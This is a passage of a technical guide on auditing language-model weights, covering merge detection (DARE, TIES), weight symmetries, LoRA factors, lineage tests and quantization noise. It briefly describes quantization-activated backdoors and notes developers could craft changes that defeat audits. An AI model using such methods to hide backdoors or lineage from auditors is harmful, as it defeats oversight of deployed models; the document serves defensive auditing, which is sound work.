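Counting the zeros in a weight difference isn't enough to detect random dropping, because rounding and trimming also produce zeros. In bfloat16, the format of Monarch-7B's file, a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so many small updates are rounded away. Rounding and trimming remove small changes, while DARE drops changes at random regardless of size. An auditor can therefore check the positions where the library vectors have their largest entries, because zeros there are hard to explain without random dropping.

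The zeros are visible only if an auditor subtracts the model that fine-tuning started from. Subtracting an earlier ancestor replaces the zeros with changes from the training in between. Yu and colleagues showed that the choice of base matters for WizardCoder-Python-13B, which started from a version of Code Llama. Most of its parameters were within 0.0002 of Code Llama's, but they often differed by more than 0.01 from those of Llama-2-13b, an earlier ancestor. Dropping 10% of the differences from Llama-2-13b reduced the model's score on a programming test from 63.41 to zero.

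Positions where only one model's entry remains can identify that model. In a DARE merge with plain addition, if only the first ingredient has an entry left at a position, the weight difference there divided by the matching entry in that ingredient's library vector is exactly λ₁/(1 − p). For eight models at p = 0.9, this happens at 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or 4.8%, of positions. A histogram of these ratios would show a sharp spike for a real ingredient, even though the cosine in that merge was only 0.11, and a smooth spread for an absent model. The test also works when the other seven models are missing from the library. Rounding blurs the spike, especially where the changes are only a few steps of the file format, and a library vector from a separate run on the same task wouldn't produce a spike.

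For TIES, the auditor can reproduce the trimming, because it depends only on the size of each library vector's entries. In the worked example, fitting the trimmed vectors instead of the full ones changes the coefficients from 1.10 and 0.43 to 1.28 and 0.86, but the position where the two models disagree still distorts the fit. Using only the positions where exactly one trimmed vector is nonzero gives 1 and 1. If eight models each keep 20% of their entries, at independent positions, about a third of all positions are usable. The auditor needs the right trimming rate, which can be found by trying several, and should ideally have all the ingredients of the merge.

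If the developer has published a merge recipe, the most direct check is to run it and subtract the result from the suspect model's weights. TIES involves no random choices, although Bolton and colleagues point out that the order can change the outcome when models are merged one after another. For DARE, the rerun must also use the same random draws to drop the same positions. Monarch-7B's recipe lists a random seed of 0. If the merging software used that seed and the auditor runs the same software version, the rerun should reproduce the dropped positions and leave almost no residual.

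## Weight symmetries and comparisons that survive them

Trimming and random dropping delete parts of a task vector and leave the rest in place, while other operations keep the whole vector but move it. Subtracting the base model's weights from the deployed model's relies on weights at the same position doing the same job in both models, which isn't always true. A *weight symmetry* is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. If someone applied one to the suspect model, the weight difference combines the changes from fine-tuning with those from the symmetry, which are usually far larger.

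In a layer with one input, one output and two hidden units, each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight. The layer then multiplies each result by that unit's outgoing weight and adds the two products.

| | Unit 1 in | Unit 2 in | Unit 1 out | Unit 2 out | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.470 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.488 |
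| Fine-tuned, units swapped | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.488 |

The task vector is (0.03, 0, 0, 0.04), with length 0.05. After the swap, the weight difference is (−0.70, 0.73, 0.74, −0.70). It is 29 times as long as the task vector and has a cosine similarity of −0.68 with it. An auditor would conclude that the developer had subtracted this fine-tune, although the model contains it in full.

In a large layer, the weights of different hidden units are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine would be close to zero instead. A complete reshuffle makes the difference about 141% as long as the layer's weights, which is easy to notice. Swapping a single pair in a layer with 11,008 hidden units makes it only about 1.9% as long, which is harder to notice from the length alone because a light fine-tune can look much the same. But the whole difference is in two units, so an auditor can find it by computing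 the length for each unit separately.

Fine-tuning rarely causes this problem. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain why for continuous symmetries. The loss is constant along such a symmetry, so its gradient in that direction is zero and plain gradient descent never moves the weights that way. The argument isn't exact for the AdamW optimizer, but Zhang and Goldstein find that models keep their coordinates through trillions of tokens of further training.

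### The symmetries of a transformer

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the known symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. They write the strictest kind as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x, where g is the transformation and θ the weights. The inert directions discussed earlier meet a weaker condition, since they leave the output unchanged only for certain inputs and only for small changes to the weights.

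The table lists the main symmetries of a transformer. In the feed-forward layer, G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In an attention head, Q, K, V and O are the query, key, value and output matrices. The residual stream is the vector that every layer reads from and adds its result to.

| Symmetry | What the model computes | Change that preserves the output |
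|---|---|---|
| Hidden-unit reordering | D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux) | G → PG, U → PU, D → DPᵀ |
| Reciprocal scaling | D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux) | U → SU, D → DS⁻¹ |
| Query–key change in a head | (Qx)ᵀ(Kx′) | Q → gQ, K → (g⁻¹)ᵀK |
| Value–output change in a head | OVx | V → HV, O → OH⁻¹ |
| Rotation of the residual stream | x, carried from layer to layer | x → Rx; matrices that read x become WRᵀ, and those that write to it become RW |

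P reorders rows, S multiplies each row by its own nonzero number, g and H are invertible matrices, and R is a rotation or reflection. For a layer with 11,008 hidden units, the number of possible orderings of those units has almost 40,000 digits.

Some of these symmetries depend on details of the architecture. In an older feed-forward layer without G, reciprocal scaling is a symmetry if σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but not if it is GELU, a smoother function. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on a word's position. For models that also normalise queries and keys, the only query–key changes Zhang and Goldstein list are sign changes, an overall factor and reordering of whole heads. Values and outputs keep much more freedom, since H has 16,384 free entries when each head has 128 coordinates.

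Rotating the residual stream can leave a model's output unchanged because rotation preserves a vector's length, so it doesn't interfere with dividing the vector by its length. But the normalisation layers of Llama and Mistral models also multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, so a rotation alone would change the output, as Thakur and Khoury point out.

Converting a model to another file format can also reorder its weights, even when nobody is trying to hide the model. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, uses the GGUF format. When its converter reads a Llama or Mistral model in Hugging Face's format, it reorders the rows of the query and key matrices, because llama.cpp and Hugging Face's code pair coordinates differently for rotary position encoding. In a head with 128 rows, only the first and last stay in place. If an auditor subtracts a Hugging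 Face base from a GGUF file without reversing this, the query and key matrices will seem to have changed enormously while the others look normal. The new order depends only on the head size, so the auditor can reverse it exactly.

### LoRA's two factors

LoRA has the same kind of freedom inside every adapter. For any invertible matrix g with as many rows as the adapter's rank,

(Bg⁻¹)(gA) = BA.

The algebra is the same as in Zhao and colleagues' example of two consecutive linear layers. For a rank-16 adapter, g has 256 free numbers per weight matrix, and none of them affects the model.

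Comparing adapters factor by factor is meaningless even at rank 1. Suppose one adapter has B = (2, 1)ᵀ and A = (3, 4), and another has B = (−2, −1)ᵀ and A = (−3, −4). The B factors have a cosine of −1, and so do the A factors, but the products BA are identical, with a cosine of 1. Averaging the two adapters factor by factor would give zero.

An auditor should therefore compare the products BA, including any scaling factor. The earlier formula ⟨B₁ᵀB₂, A₁A₂ᵀ⟩ still works because g cancels out. An auditor who needs separate factors can compute the singular vectors of BA. If the nonzero singular values are all different, the corresponding vectors are unique, except that the two vectors in any input–output pair can change sign together.

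The ambiguity doesn't affect the weight difference itself, which is already the product.

### How much a plain comparison loses

Thakur and Khoury reordered the feed-forward units of one public fine-tune from each of four model families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5), then compared the raw weights with those of the base. The cosine similarity fell by 0.93 to 0.99. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the reordered models scored at most 0.07. Two pairs of independently trained models scored 0.09 and 0.16, so by this measure each reordered fine-tune was less similar to its own base than the models in either pair were to each other.

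In a benchmark of 52 pairs of small networks, reordering lowered the AUROC of the raw cosine from 1.00 to 0.86. The gap between the average scores of descendants and other models fell from 76 standard deviations to 2. On small GPT-2 models, the AUROC stayed at 1.00 even though the scores fell by 97% and the gap shrank from 31 standard deviations to 0.8. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay perfect when the gap has nearly disappeared.

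### Products of paired matrices

Thakur and Khoury avoid this loss by comparing the product M = W(out)·W(in) for each block, where W(in) carries the residual stream into the hidden units and W(out) carries the result back. Reordering and scaling cancel:

(W(out)Pᵀ)(PW(in)) = M and (W(out)S⁻¹)(SW(in)) = M.

In the two-unit layer, the fine-tuned product is 0.20 × 1.03 + 0.94 × 0.30 = 0.488 whichever unit comes first. For gated layers like those in the table, the comparison uses DU.

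As mentioned earlier, these products have a similar component in any trained model of this type. It lies along the identity matrix and builds up in blocks that add their output back to their own input. The strength of that component says nothing about ancestry: used alone, it had an AUROC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing. Thakur and Khoury therefore remove it:

C = M − (tr(M)/d)·I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the width of the residual stream. They call the result, scaled to length 1, a *centered residual signature*. A matching algorithm then pairs up the blocks of the two models, and the lineage score is the average cosine between paired signatures.

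On the four reordered public models, this score changed by less than one part in ten million. In the GPT-2 benchmark, without reordering, the score averaged 0.999 for quantized descendants, 0.998 for models with a merged LoRA adapter, 0.980 for fully fine-tuned models and 0.937 for pruned models. It averaged 0.002 for distilled students and 0.003 for independent models. Computing the score took about 5 milliseconds per pair, compared with 388 milliseconds for a method that searches for the best alignment of hidden units.

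These results are good for establishing ancestry, but an auditor can learn very little from them about the training task. Two fine-tunes of one base would both score near 1, whatever they had learned. The score also requires models of equal depth and width, and it changes under a rotation of the residual stream, which turns M into RMRᵀ.

### Fingerprints from singular values

Reordering a matrix's rows or columns, or rotating its input or output, leaves its singular values unchanged. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use this to compare models of different sizes. For every matrix they compute the *spectral energy*

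t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values. Each type of matrix gives a curve across the layers. They stretch the curves of the shallower model to match the deeper one, correlate the two models' curves for each of seven matrix types, and average the correlations.

They tested the score on pairs of models that were unrelated, came from the same series but differed in size (such as Qwen2.5-3B and 7B), or shared a base. The score separated unrelated from same-series pairs with an AUROC of 0.850, and same-series from shared-base pairs perfectly. The standard-deviation curves that Yoon and colleagues used in the Pangu dispute had an AUROC of 0.655 on the first comparison.

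That improvement is a little surprising, because the two measures contain almost the same information. If a matrix's entries average zero, its spectral energy is their standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of entries. The improvement may come from including the feed-forward matrices. It is also unstable. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test after adding very slight noise to the weights, three of the ten same-series scores fell sharply, one from 0.617 to 0.029, but the shared-base scores hardly moved.

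Every shared-base pair scored at least 0.997, so spectral energy can't distinguish one fine-tune from another. For that, Chen and colleagues compare directions. They take the 256 strongest output directions of each matrix in both models and measure the angles between the two sets, then average the cosines of the largest angles in the layers where the models differ most. For Llama-3.1-8B and versions of it fine-tuned on increasing shares of Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, this score fell steadily:

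| Share of Alpaca used | Directional score against the base |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.976 |
| 25% | 0.935 |
| 50% | 0.903 |
| 100% | 0.889 |

The score therefore measures how far fine-tuning turned a model's strongest directions, so training on legal text and training on medical text could produce the same score. The score is also less robust to reordering than spectral energy, because reordering hidden units changes the output directions of G and U, though not those of D, whose outputs go to the residual stream. An auditor who suspects reordering could compute the score using only the matrices that write to the residual stream.

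### Using symmetry to get p-values

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses reorderings of a model's hidden units as the null distribution for testing whether two models are independent. Random initialisation puts the units in no particular order and standard optimisers treat them all alike, so training was equally likely to produce the same units in any other order. If the two models are independent, the real order of the first model's units should match the second model no better than a shuffled order does.

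The test makes many copies of the first model with its hidden units shuffled, measures each copy's similarity to the second model, and ranks the original's similarity among the results. With 999 shuffles, the p-value can be as low as 0.001, and the test needs no independently trained reference models. The assumptions apply only to the first model, so a developer can test a suspect model without trusting its supplier.

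A quicker version pairs every hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are at the same positions, as most should be if one model is a fine-tune of the other. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Some of these pairs included Llemma, which they describe as Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that the leaked model Miqu-70B came from Llama 2-70B.

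If somebody reorders a fine-tune's units after training, their order matches the base model's no better than a shuffled one would, so the test can't detect that the two models are related. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for this case, which aligns the units by how they respond to inputs and then measures similarity. Its output isn't an exact p-value, but it was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 over 141 independent pairs of models and was close to zero for every related pair they tried. The test could also identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B the layers of Llama 3.2-3B came from.

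To test for a task vector, an auditor still needs a null distribution from ordinary fine-tunes. Shuffling the library vector's hidden units and recomputing its cosine with the weight difference doesn't provide a valid one. All fine-tunes of one base share the base's unit order, and shuffling destroys any similarity that comes from this shared order. Even an unrelated fine-tune would therefore match the original library vector better than nearly all the shuffled copies, and so get a tiny p-value.

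### Estimating the transformation

None of these invariants tells the auditor which transformation separates two models. Zhang and Goldstein estimate it, beginning with the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens have names, so the auditor knows which rows correspond. If E is the base's embedding matrix and E′ the suspect's, then

E′ = ERᵀ + N,

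where R is an unknown rotation or reordering of the residual stream and N is the change due to training. To find the R that fits best, they compute the singular value decomposition E′ᵀE = XΣYᵀ and take R̂ = XYᵀ. They then look for the reordering P closest to R̂. The strength of the match is the trace c = tr(PR̂ᵀ), which is at most n, the width of the stream. For unrelated models, they treat R̂ as a uniformly random rotation, which gives approximately

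p ≤ n!·exp(−c²/2).

The factor n! allows for having searched through every possible order.

On LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated language models, the method classified every pair correctly, compared with 99.6% for the best earlier method. Any p-value threshold between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ would have given the same classifications. The exponents depend on an idealised model of unrelated embeddings, so their size deserves little weight, but the related and unrelated pairs are clearly far apart.

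The same procedure can match up layers. Bin Adil and Aamir's scan couldn't match SOLAR-10.7B to a parent, but Zhang and Goldstein found that it was built from the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by the last 24. An auditor can therefore subtract the corresponding Mistral layer from each SOLAR layer, even though the two models have different depths.

The method also counts two models as related if they began from the same random seed, because they then share an initialisation even if neither was built from the other's trained weights. Zhang and Goldstein say it can't yet show which of two related models is closer to a third. Matching a task vector requires even finer distinctions.

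### Aligning before subtracting

A lineage test only has to show that two models are much more alike than chance. But to match a task vector, an auditor has to undo the transformation and then subtract, and any error in undoing it acts on the full weights. If the task vector is 2% as long as the weights, an alignment error of 2% is as large as the task vector itself.

One of Zhang and Goldstein's experiments shows how different these two requirements are. They replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B with zeros and trained the model on 12 billion tokens with a different vocabulary. Using the tokens that both vocabularies contain, they found a trace of 325.9 out of a possible 896, with a p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The relative error of an estimated rotation is √(2(1 − c/n)), which is 113% for c = 325.9 and n = 896. Subtracting after applying R̂ would give an error 56 times as long as a 2% task vector.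 But the closest reordering had all 896 coordinates in the right place, so using P instead of R̂ would eliminate the error.

Reorderings are easy to undo because each hidden unit has one correct position, and a known base makes that position obvious. After a light fine-tune, a unit's weights have a cosine of about 0.9998 with the same unit in the base and close to 0 with the others. The auditor matches the units, puts them back in order and subtracts the base. Reordering doesn't change the weights' values, so the result is the original weight difference. If the auditor confuses two nearly identical units, the error is small.

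The auditor needs to do this only once per suspect, because all the library vectors come from the same base and share its coordinates. Independently trained models are much harder to align, because a unit in one may have no counterpart in the other.

Transformations that can vary continuously leave some error, because the auditor has to estimate them from weights that fine-tuning has also changed. The table gives the rough size of this error for a model with a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It assumes that fine-tuning changed every matrix by the same small percentage, in directions unrelated to the base weights.

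| What the auditor estimates | Estimated from | Error as a share of the task vector's length |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the hidden units | Each unit's weights | 0% |
| One scaling factor per hidden unit | That unit's row of U | 2% |
| A 128 × 128 matrix H per attention head | That head's V | 18% |
| Rotation of the residual stream | Token embeddings | 25% |

A 25% error lowers the cosine between the recovered difference and the true task vector only to 0.97, so under these assumptions alignment to a known base is accurate enough for matching. For the value–output change, the auditor would fit H to the base by ordinary least squares. Zhang and Goldstein fit only rotations at that step and warn that their method may not recover a general invertible H.

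The last row comes from the approximation

alignment error ≈ ε·√(d/2N),

where ε is the relative change in the embeddings, d is the width of the stream and N is now the number of tokens. Zhang and Goldstein's own data provide a check. They added noise 10% as large as the embeddings to two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B. The formula predicts alignment errors of 0.6% and 1.1% of the weights, and their published traces imply 0.6% and 1.2%.

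The formula also shows when alignment will fail. If the embeddings changed by 10% and everything else by 2%, the error is 2.5% of the weights, which is longer than the task vector, and the cosine between the recovered difference and the task vector falls to about 0.62. Long further training or a new vocabulary can change the embeddings this much. If the developer used LoRA on the attention matrices alone, the embeddings didn't change, and the auditor can recover the rotation up to rounding error. When the embeddings have changed a lot, the auditor can fit the rotation to all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream, after accounting for the symmetries of the hidden units and heads. In a seven-billion-parameter model, these matrices provide about 1.6 million rows or columns, which would reduce the 25% in the table to about 4%.

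Fitting a continuous transformation also removes any part of the task vector that looks like a symmetry. If fine-tuning scaled up a row of U and scaled down the matching column of D, the alignment would undo the change. Training should produce little change of this kind, by the zero-gradient argument. The auditor should still apply the same alignment to the ordinary fine-tunes in the null distribution, so that anything it removes from the task vector being tested is also removed from theirs.

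For reordering and scaling, there may be a way to match task vectors without any alignment. The change in the product DU is

ΔM = ΔD·U + D·ΔU + ΔD·ΔU,

where U and D are the base's matrices. The first two terms are linear in the task vector. If fine-tuning changes the weights by 2%, the last term is only about 1% as long as the other two combined, so the ΔM of a plain merge is close to λ₁ΔM₁ + λ₂ΔM₂ + …. An auditor could compute ΔM for every library entry and run the usual regression on those. In the two-unit layer, ΔM is 0.018 with or without the swap. This comparison ignores the matrix G, and different task vectors can produce the same ΔM, so it would probably be less sensitive than subtracting aligned weights. Thakur and Khoury compare whole products and don't test their differences.

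After undoing any of these transformations, the auditor can check the length of the resulting difference. If it falls from 141% of the weights' length to a few per cent, the alignment is at least roughly right, though the remaining difference could still include an error of 1% or 2%. If it stays large, the auditor may have the wrong base, or the model may have had a great deal of further training or gone through a change that isn't in the table. Zhang and Goldstein note that their list of symmetries is far from complete. A developer who knows which comparison an auditor will use may also be able to find changes that defeat it.

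## Quantization and added noise

Quantization stores weights at lower numerical precision by rounding each one to a point on a coarse grid. Unlike reordering hidden units, this leaves each weight in place but changes its value slightly. The rounding error becomes part of the weight difference, and in a 4-bit file it is often much larger than the change from fine-tuning.

### Grid spacing and the size of a fine-tune

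Developers usually release models in bfloat16, a format with 16 bits per weight: one for the sign, eight for a power of two and seven for the position between that power and the next. This gives 128 evenly spaced steps from each power of two to the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding moves it by at most 0.00006. Over a whole model, the vector of rounding errors is about 0.15% as long as the vector of weights.

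A 4-bit format has only 16 values for each group of weights. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Quantization for Memory-Efficient Model Merging*, give the spacing of an evenly spaced b-bit grid as

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᵇ − 1).

For weights between −0.065 and 0.065, four-bit quantization gives a spacing Δ of 0.0087, about 70 times the bfloat16 spacing near 0.02. If the rounding errors are spread evenly over a step, their standard deviation is Δ/√12, or 0.0025.

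*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* measured how far training moved the weights of several public models and how many stored weights stayed exactly the same.

| Training | Length of change relative to weights | Weights exactly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement-learning stage | 0.3% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference-training stage | 0.4% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14% |
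| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base to instruct | 12.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to Coder | 92% | 0.1% |

For a weight of 0.02, a 1.2% change is 0.00024, which is two bfloat16 steps but only about 1/36 of the 4-bit step above. Bfloat16 is therefore fine enough to record most of these changes in individual weights, unlike a 4-bit format.

### Small updates in reinforcement learning

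Reinforcement learning usually changes weights in very small steps. With a learning rate of 0.000001, the Adam optimiser typically moves a weight by about that amount per step. A weight of 0.02 would have to move about 60 times that far for its bfloat16 value to change.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights kept the same bfloat16 value from one training step to the next in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, even though about 99% of weights had nonzero gradients. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that only 0.4–0.5% of weights changed per step in Qwen3-1.7B.

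An auditor sees the total change, though, and small updates can add up. Training software normally keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounds it to bfloat16 for use. A weight's bfloat16 value changes once its master value crosses a rounding boundary. For a weight of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.000003, Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that this takes about 13 steps in the same direction. They cite earlier work in which whole reinforcement-learning runs changed 5–30% of the stored weights, and other work in which no weights stayed unchanged when all training and storage used 32 bits. So a weight difference with many zeros doesn't show that training targeted a small part of the model.

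Without a precise master copy, the small updates are permanently lost. The first training runs for *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* stored the weights in bfloat16 throughout, and 77–98% of the weights never changed. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports the same problem in models that control robots.

How much of a task vector survives rounding depends on its size in grid steps. The table assumes that the base model's weights are exact bfloat16 values, the total changes follow a normal distribution, and the developer rounds to the nearest value once, at the end.

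| Typical change, in grid steps | Weights unchanged | Cosine with unrounded vector | Projection coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 (0.0002 at a weight of 0.02) | 24% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 95% | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | nearly all | about 0 | about 0 |

The coefficient is almost unbiased until the typical change falls below half a step. OLMo 2's reinforcement-learning stage left 52% of weights unchanged, fewer than in the second row, so rounding probably biased its coefficient little. In a merge, only the combined change of all the ingredients has to be large enough. An ingredient whose change is too small to move a weight across a rounding boundary alone can still affect which weights cross when the other ingredients move them most of the way.

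Gao and Gao recommend stochastic rounding, which rounds each weight at random to one of the two neighbouring representable values, with the nearer one more likely. The expected result equals the unrounded weight, so the projection coefficient stays unbiased however small the weight change is, much as it does under DARE with rescaling. Every training framework they examined rounds to the nearest value instead.

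An auditor should ask for the deployed file rather than the master copy, because the format in which the weights are saved can change how well the model performs. One master copy scored 58.5% on HumanEval+, a programming test, when saved in bfloat16, but only 16.5% in float16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing between values. The float16 version kept small accumulated changes that the model had never used during training. Both files could match the same library vector despite the large difference in their scores.

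### The matching statistic under noise

Suppose a suspect model contains a library vector t at full strength, and rounding adds an independent error e with standard deviation s to each weight. The weight difference is then D = t + e. If t has N entries of typical size σ, its length is σ√N, and the two measures of a match become

cosine ≈ σ / √(σ² + s²) and â = 1 + ⟨e, t⟩ / |t|².

The standard error of â is s/(σ√N).

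If fine-tuning changes each of 100 million weights by 0.0002 and the rounding error is 0.0025 per weight, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.08. The match is easy to detect despite the low cosine, because â still has an expected value of 1 and its standard error is only 0.00125, which puts the projection about 800 standard errors from zero.

The coefficient stays accurate because positive and negative errors largely cancel in the inner product. The errors do lower the cosine, because it divides by the length of D, and every error adds its square to the squared length. Using more weights makes the coefficient more precise but doesn't raise the cosine. The fit residual is also useless as a measure of what the library is missing, since 99.4% of the squared length of D is now rounding error.

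The figure of 800 greatly overstates how well this test can identify a model's training, because it comes from comparing the suspect with a model whose weight difference is only rounding error. Real models without the library checkpoint have their own fine-tuning changes.

| What the suspect contains | Cosine with t before rounding | Cosine after rounding | Projection, in standard errors from zero |
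|---|---|---|---|
| The library checkpoint | 1 | 0.08 | 800 |
| A separate run on the same task | 0.2 | 0.016 | 160 |
| An unrelated fine-tune | 0.05 | 0.004 | 40 |

The table assumes vectors of equal length. Even the unrelated fine-tune is 40 standard errors from zero, so an auditor who relied on sampling error would call it a match. If ordinary fine-tunes have coefficients that average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, as in the earlier example with twenty references, the library checkpoint is about 47 standard deviations above their average. Rounding raises that standard deviation only from 0.02 to 0.02004, so nearly all of the null distribution's width comes from differences between real fine-tunes.

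The calculation also applies only to matches from the same training run, because it assumes that the model contains the exact library vector. A separate run on the same task has a coefficient of 0.2 here, both before and after rounding, because averaging over 100 million weights removes the noise but doesn't make the two runs more similar.

An auditor should quantize every reference with the same software and settings as the suspect, so that they carry the same noise. In the table, a quantized model from a separate run on the right task has a cosine of 0.016, below the 0.05 of an unrelated fine-tune at full precision. An auditor who compared these two values would dismiss the better match.

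Matching the noise also matters for coefficients when the auditor reads only part of the file. Reading 500,000 weights instead of 100 million raises the standard error to 0.018, almost as large as the spread between references. The auditor therefore needs a larger sample of weights for a quantized suspect than for a bfloat16 one.

### Rounding errors that two models share

Rounding error depends on the weights, because a weight's position on the grid determines its error. When fine-tuning moves weights by much less than one grid step, most weights in two fine-tunes of the same base round to the same value. The two models then have nearly the same rounding error, which dominates both of their weight differences from the full-precision base.

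The next table continues the example with changes of 0.0002 and a 4-bit spacing of 0.0087. It assumes that both models use the same grid, that the base's weights are spread evenly between grid points, and that the unrelated fine-tunes are perpendicular at full precision.

| Base subtracted | Library vector | Cosine if the model contains the checkpoint | Cosine for an unrelated fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
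| Full precision | Full precision | 0.08 | 0 |
| 4-bit | Full precision | 0.17 | 0 |
| Full precision | From a 4-bit file | 1 | 0.84 |
| 4-bit | From a 4-bit file | 1 | 0.29 |

The third row shows the setup to avoid, in which an auditor builds a library from 4-bit downloads and subtracts the original base. Every 4-bit fine-tune then strongly resembles every other because they share quantization error. Quantizing the base first removes much of this error but not all of it, because the weights closest to a rounding boundary are the most likely to change in both models. The best setup is a full-precision library and a base quantized the same way as the suspect model. Fine-tuning also shifts the grid slightly by changing the largest and smallest weights in each group, so results for real files will differ somewhat from these figures.

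Attackers can also exploit rounding. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) studies attacks in which quantizing a model activates a backdoor. It treats the difference between the full-precision model and its quantized version as a structured change that can itself encode malicious behaviour. An auditor who examined only the full-precision file, or assumed that rounding error was harmless noise, could miss the backdoor.

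### Quantized copies and light fine-tunes

Rounding weights to 4 bits has little effect on lineage matching. Bin Adil and Aamir matched a compressed Mistral-7B-v0.1 to its original with a cosine of 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model. The compressed file was in Q4_K_M, one of llama.cpp's 4-bit formats. These formats pack a fixed number of weights into each block of bytes, so modelDNA can fetch only the blocks that contain its sample positions and convert them back to ordinary numbers. It read 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file.

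A cosine of 0.998 implies a rounding error about 6% as long as the weights, if the error is perpendicular to them. With that much error, a fine-tuning change 1.2% as long as the weights, like that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, would have a cosine of about 0.19 with the same change before rounding. A change of 8.4% would have a cosine of 0.80. Rounding therefore harms a task-vector match much more when fine-tuning moved the weights less.

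The same 6% makes quantized copies easy to confuse with fine-tunes. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports that SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct differs from its base by 6.2%, with a raw cosine of about 0.998. At four bits and below, modelDNA labels a quantized copy of a base as a fine-tune, with a note that it may equally be a copy. The confusion doesn't affect which parent modelDNA names.

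The tool can also make the opposite mistake. It labelled Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a real fine-tune, as a quantized copy of Llama-2-7b. The cosine between the two models is 0.9998, above the tool's threshold of 0.999 for a copy in another format, and the fine-tune was released in bfloat16 while its parent was in float16. Bin Adil and Aamir conclude that separating the two cases requires a test on the weight difference instead of a cosine threshold.

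The simplest such test is to quantize the base with the same software and settings and compare the stored numbers, which should be identical for a plain copy. If the settings are unknown, the auditor can measure the *stable rank* of the weight difference, which is the matrix's squared length divided by the square of its largest singular value. Stable rank is low when a few singular directions dominate. For SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, the average stable rank of the weight changes was 0.075 of the maximum, compared with 0.336 for random matrices. Rounding error should be much closer to the random value, though groups with unusually large weights could give it some structure. The auditor should therefore compare the suspect with real quantized copies as well as with random matrices.

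Some 4-bit formats are harder to read. GPTQ packs its weights in a way that modelDNA doesn't decode, so the tool gave no verdict for one GPTQ model. It still ranked the true parent first using the parts it could read.

### Recovering task vectors after quantization

Most tests of quantized models are tests of lineage. Thakur and Khoury's lineage score, for example, also recognised small networks with random noise of standard deviation 0.02 added to their weights. But recognising a descendant doesn't show that its task vector is still readable.

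Kim and colleagues came closer to testing that. They quantized eight CLIP fine-tunes, subtracted the original base, and measured the distance between each recovered task vector and the true one. Subtracting first and then quantizing the task vector gave much smaller errors, because task vectors span a range about ten times narrower than the weights. The table shows average accuracy over the eight tasks for the small CLIP model.

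| What they quantized | Separate models | Merge by plain addition | Merge with TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| Checkpoints, 8 bits | 90.4% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Checkpoints, 4 bits | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Task vectors, 4 bits | 90.5% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Task vectors, 3 bits | 90.7% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| Task vectors, 2 bits | 83.5% | 62.1% | 62.6% |

With 8-bit checkpoints, TIES lost far more accuracy than plain addition. Many of the large entries that TIES keeps may be rounding errors from quantization. An auditor should therefore be cautious about trimming a weight difference computed from a quantized checkpoint.

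The collapse at 4 bits is weak evidence about current language-model files. Kim and colleagues used one grid for each whole weight matrix, so a single unusually large weight made the grid coarser for all the others. Formats that give each small block its own grid avoid most of this damage. The experiment also measured only distance and accuracy. It did not test whether each recovered vector matched its own library entry better than the other seven, which would be easy to check because the checkpoints are public.

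Quantization reduces the space needed to store a library of task vectors. Quantizing twenty task vectors for the larger CLIP model to 4 bits shrank them from 22.8 gigabytes at full precision to 2.9 gigabytes, with almost no effect on accuracy. An auditor should check that quantization also preserves the cosine similarities.

### How much noise a model can tolerate

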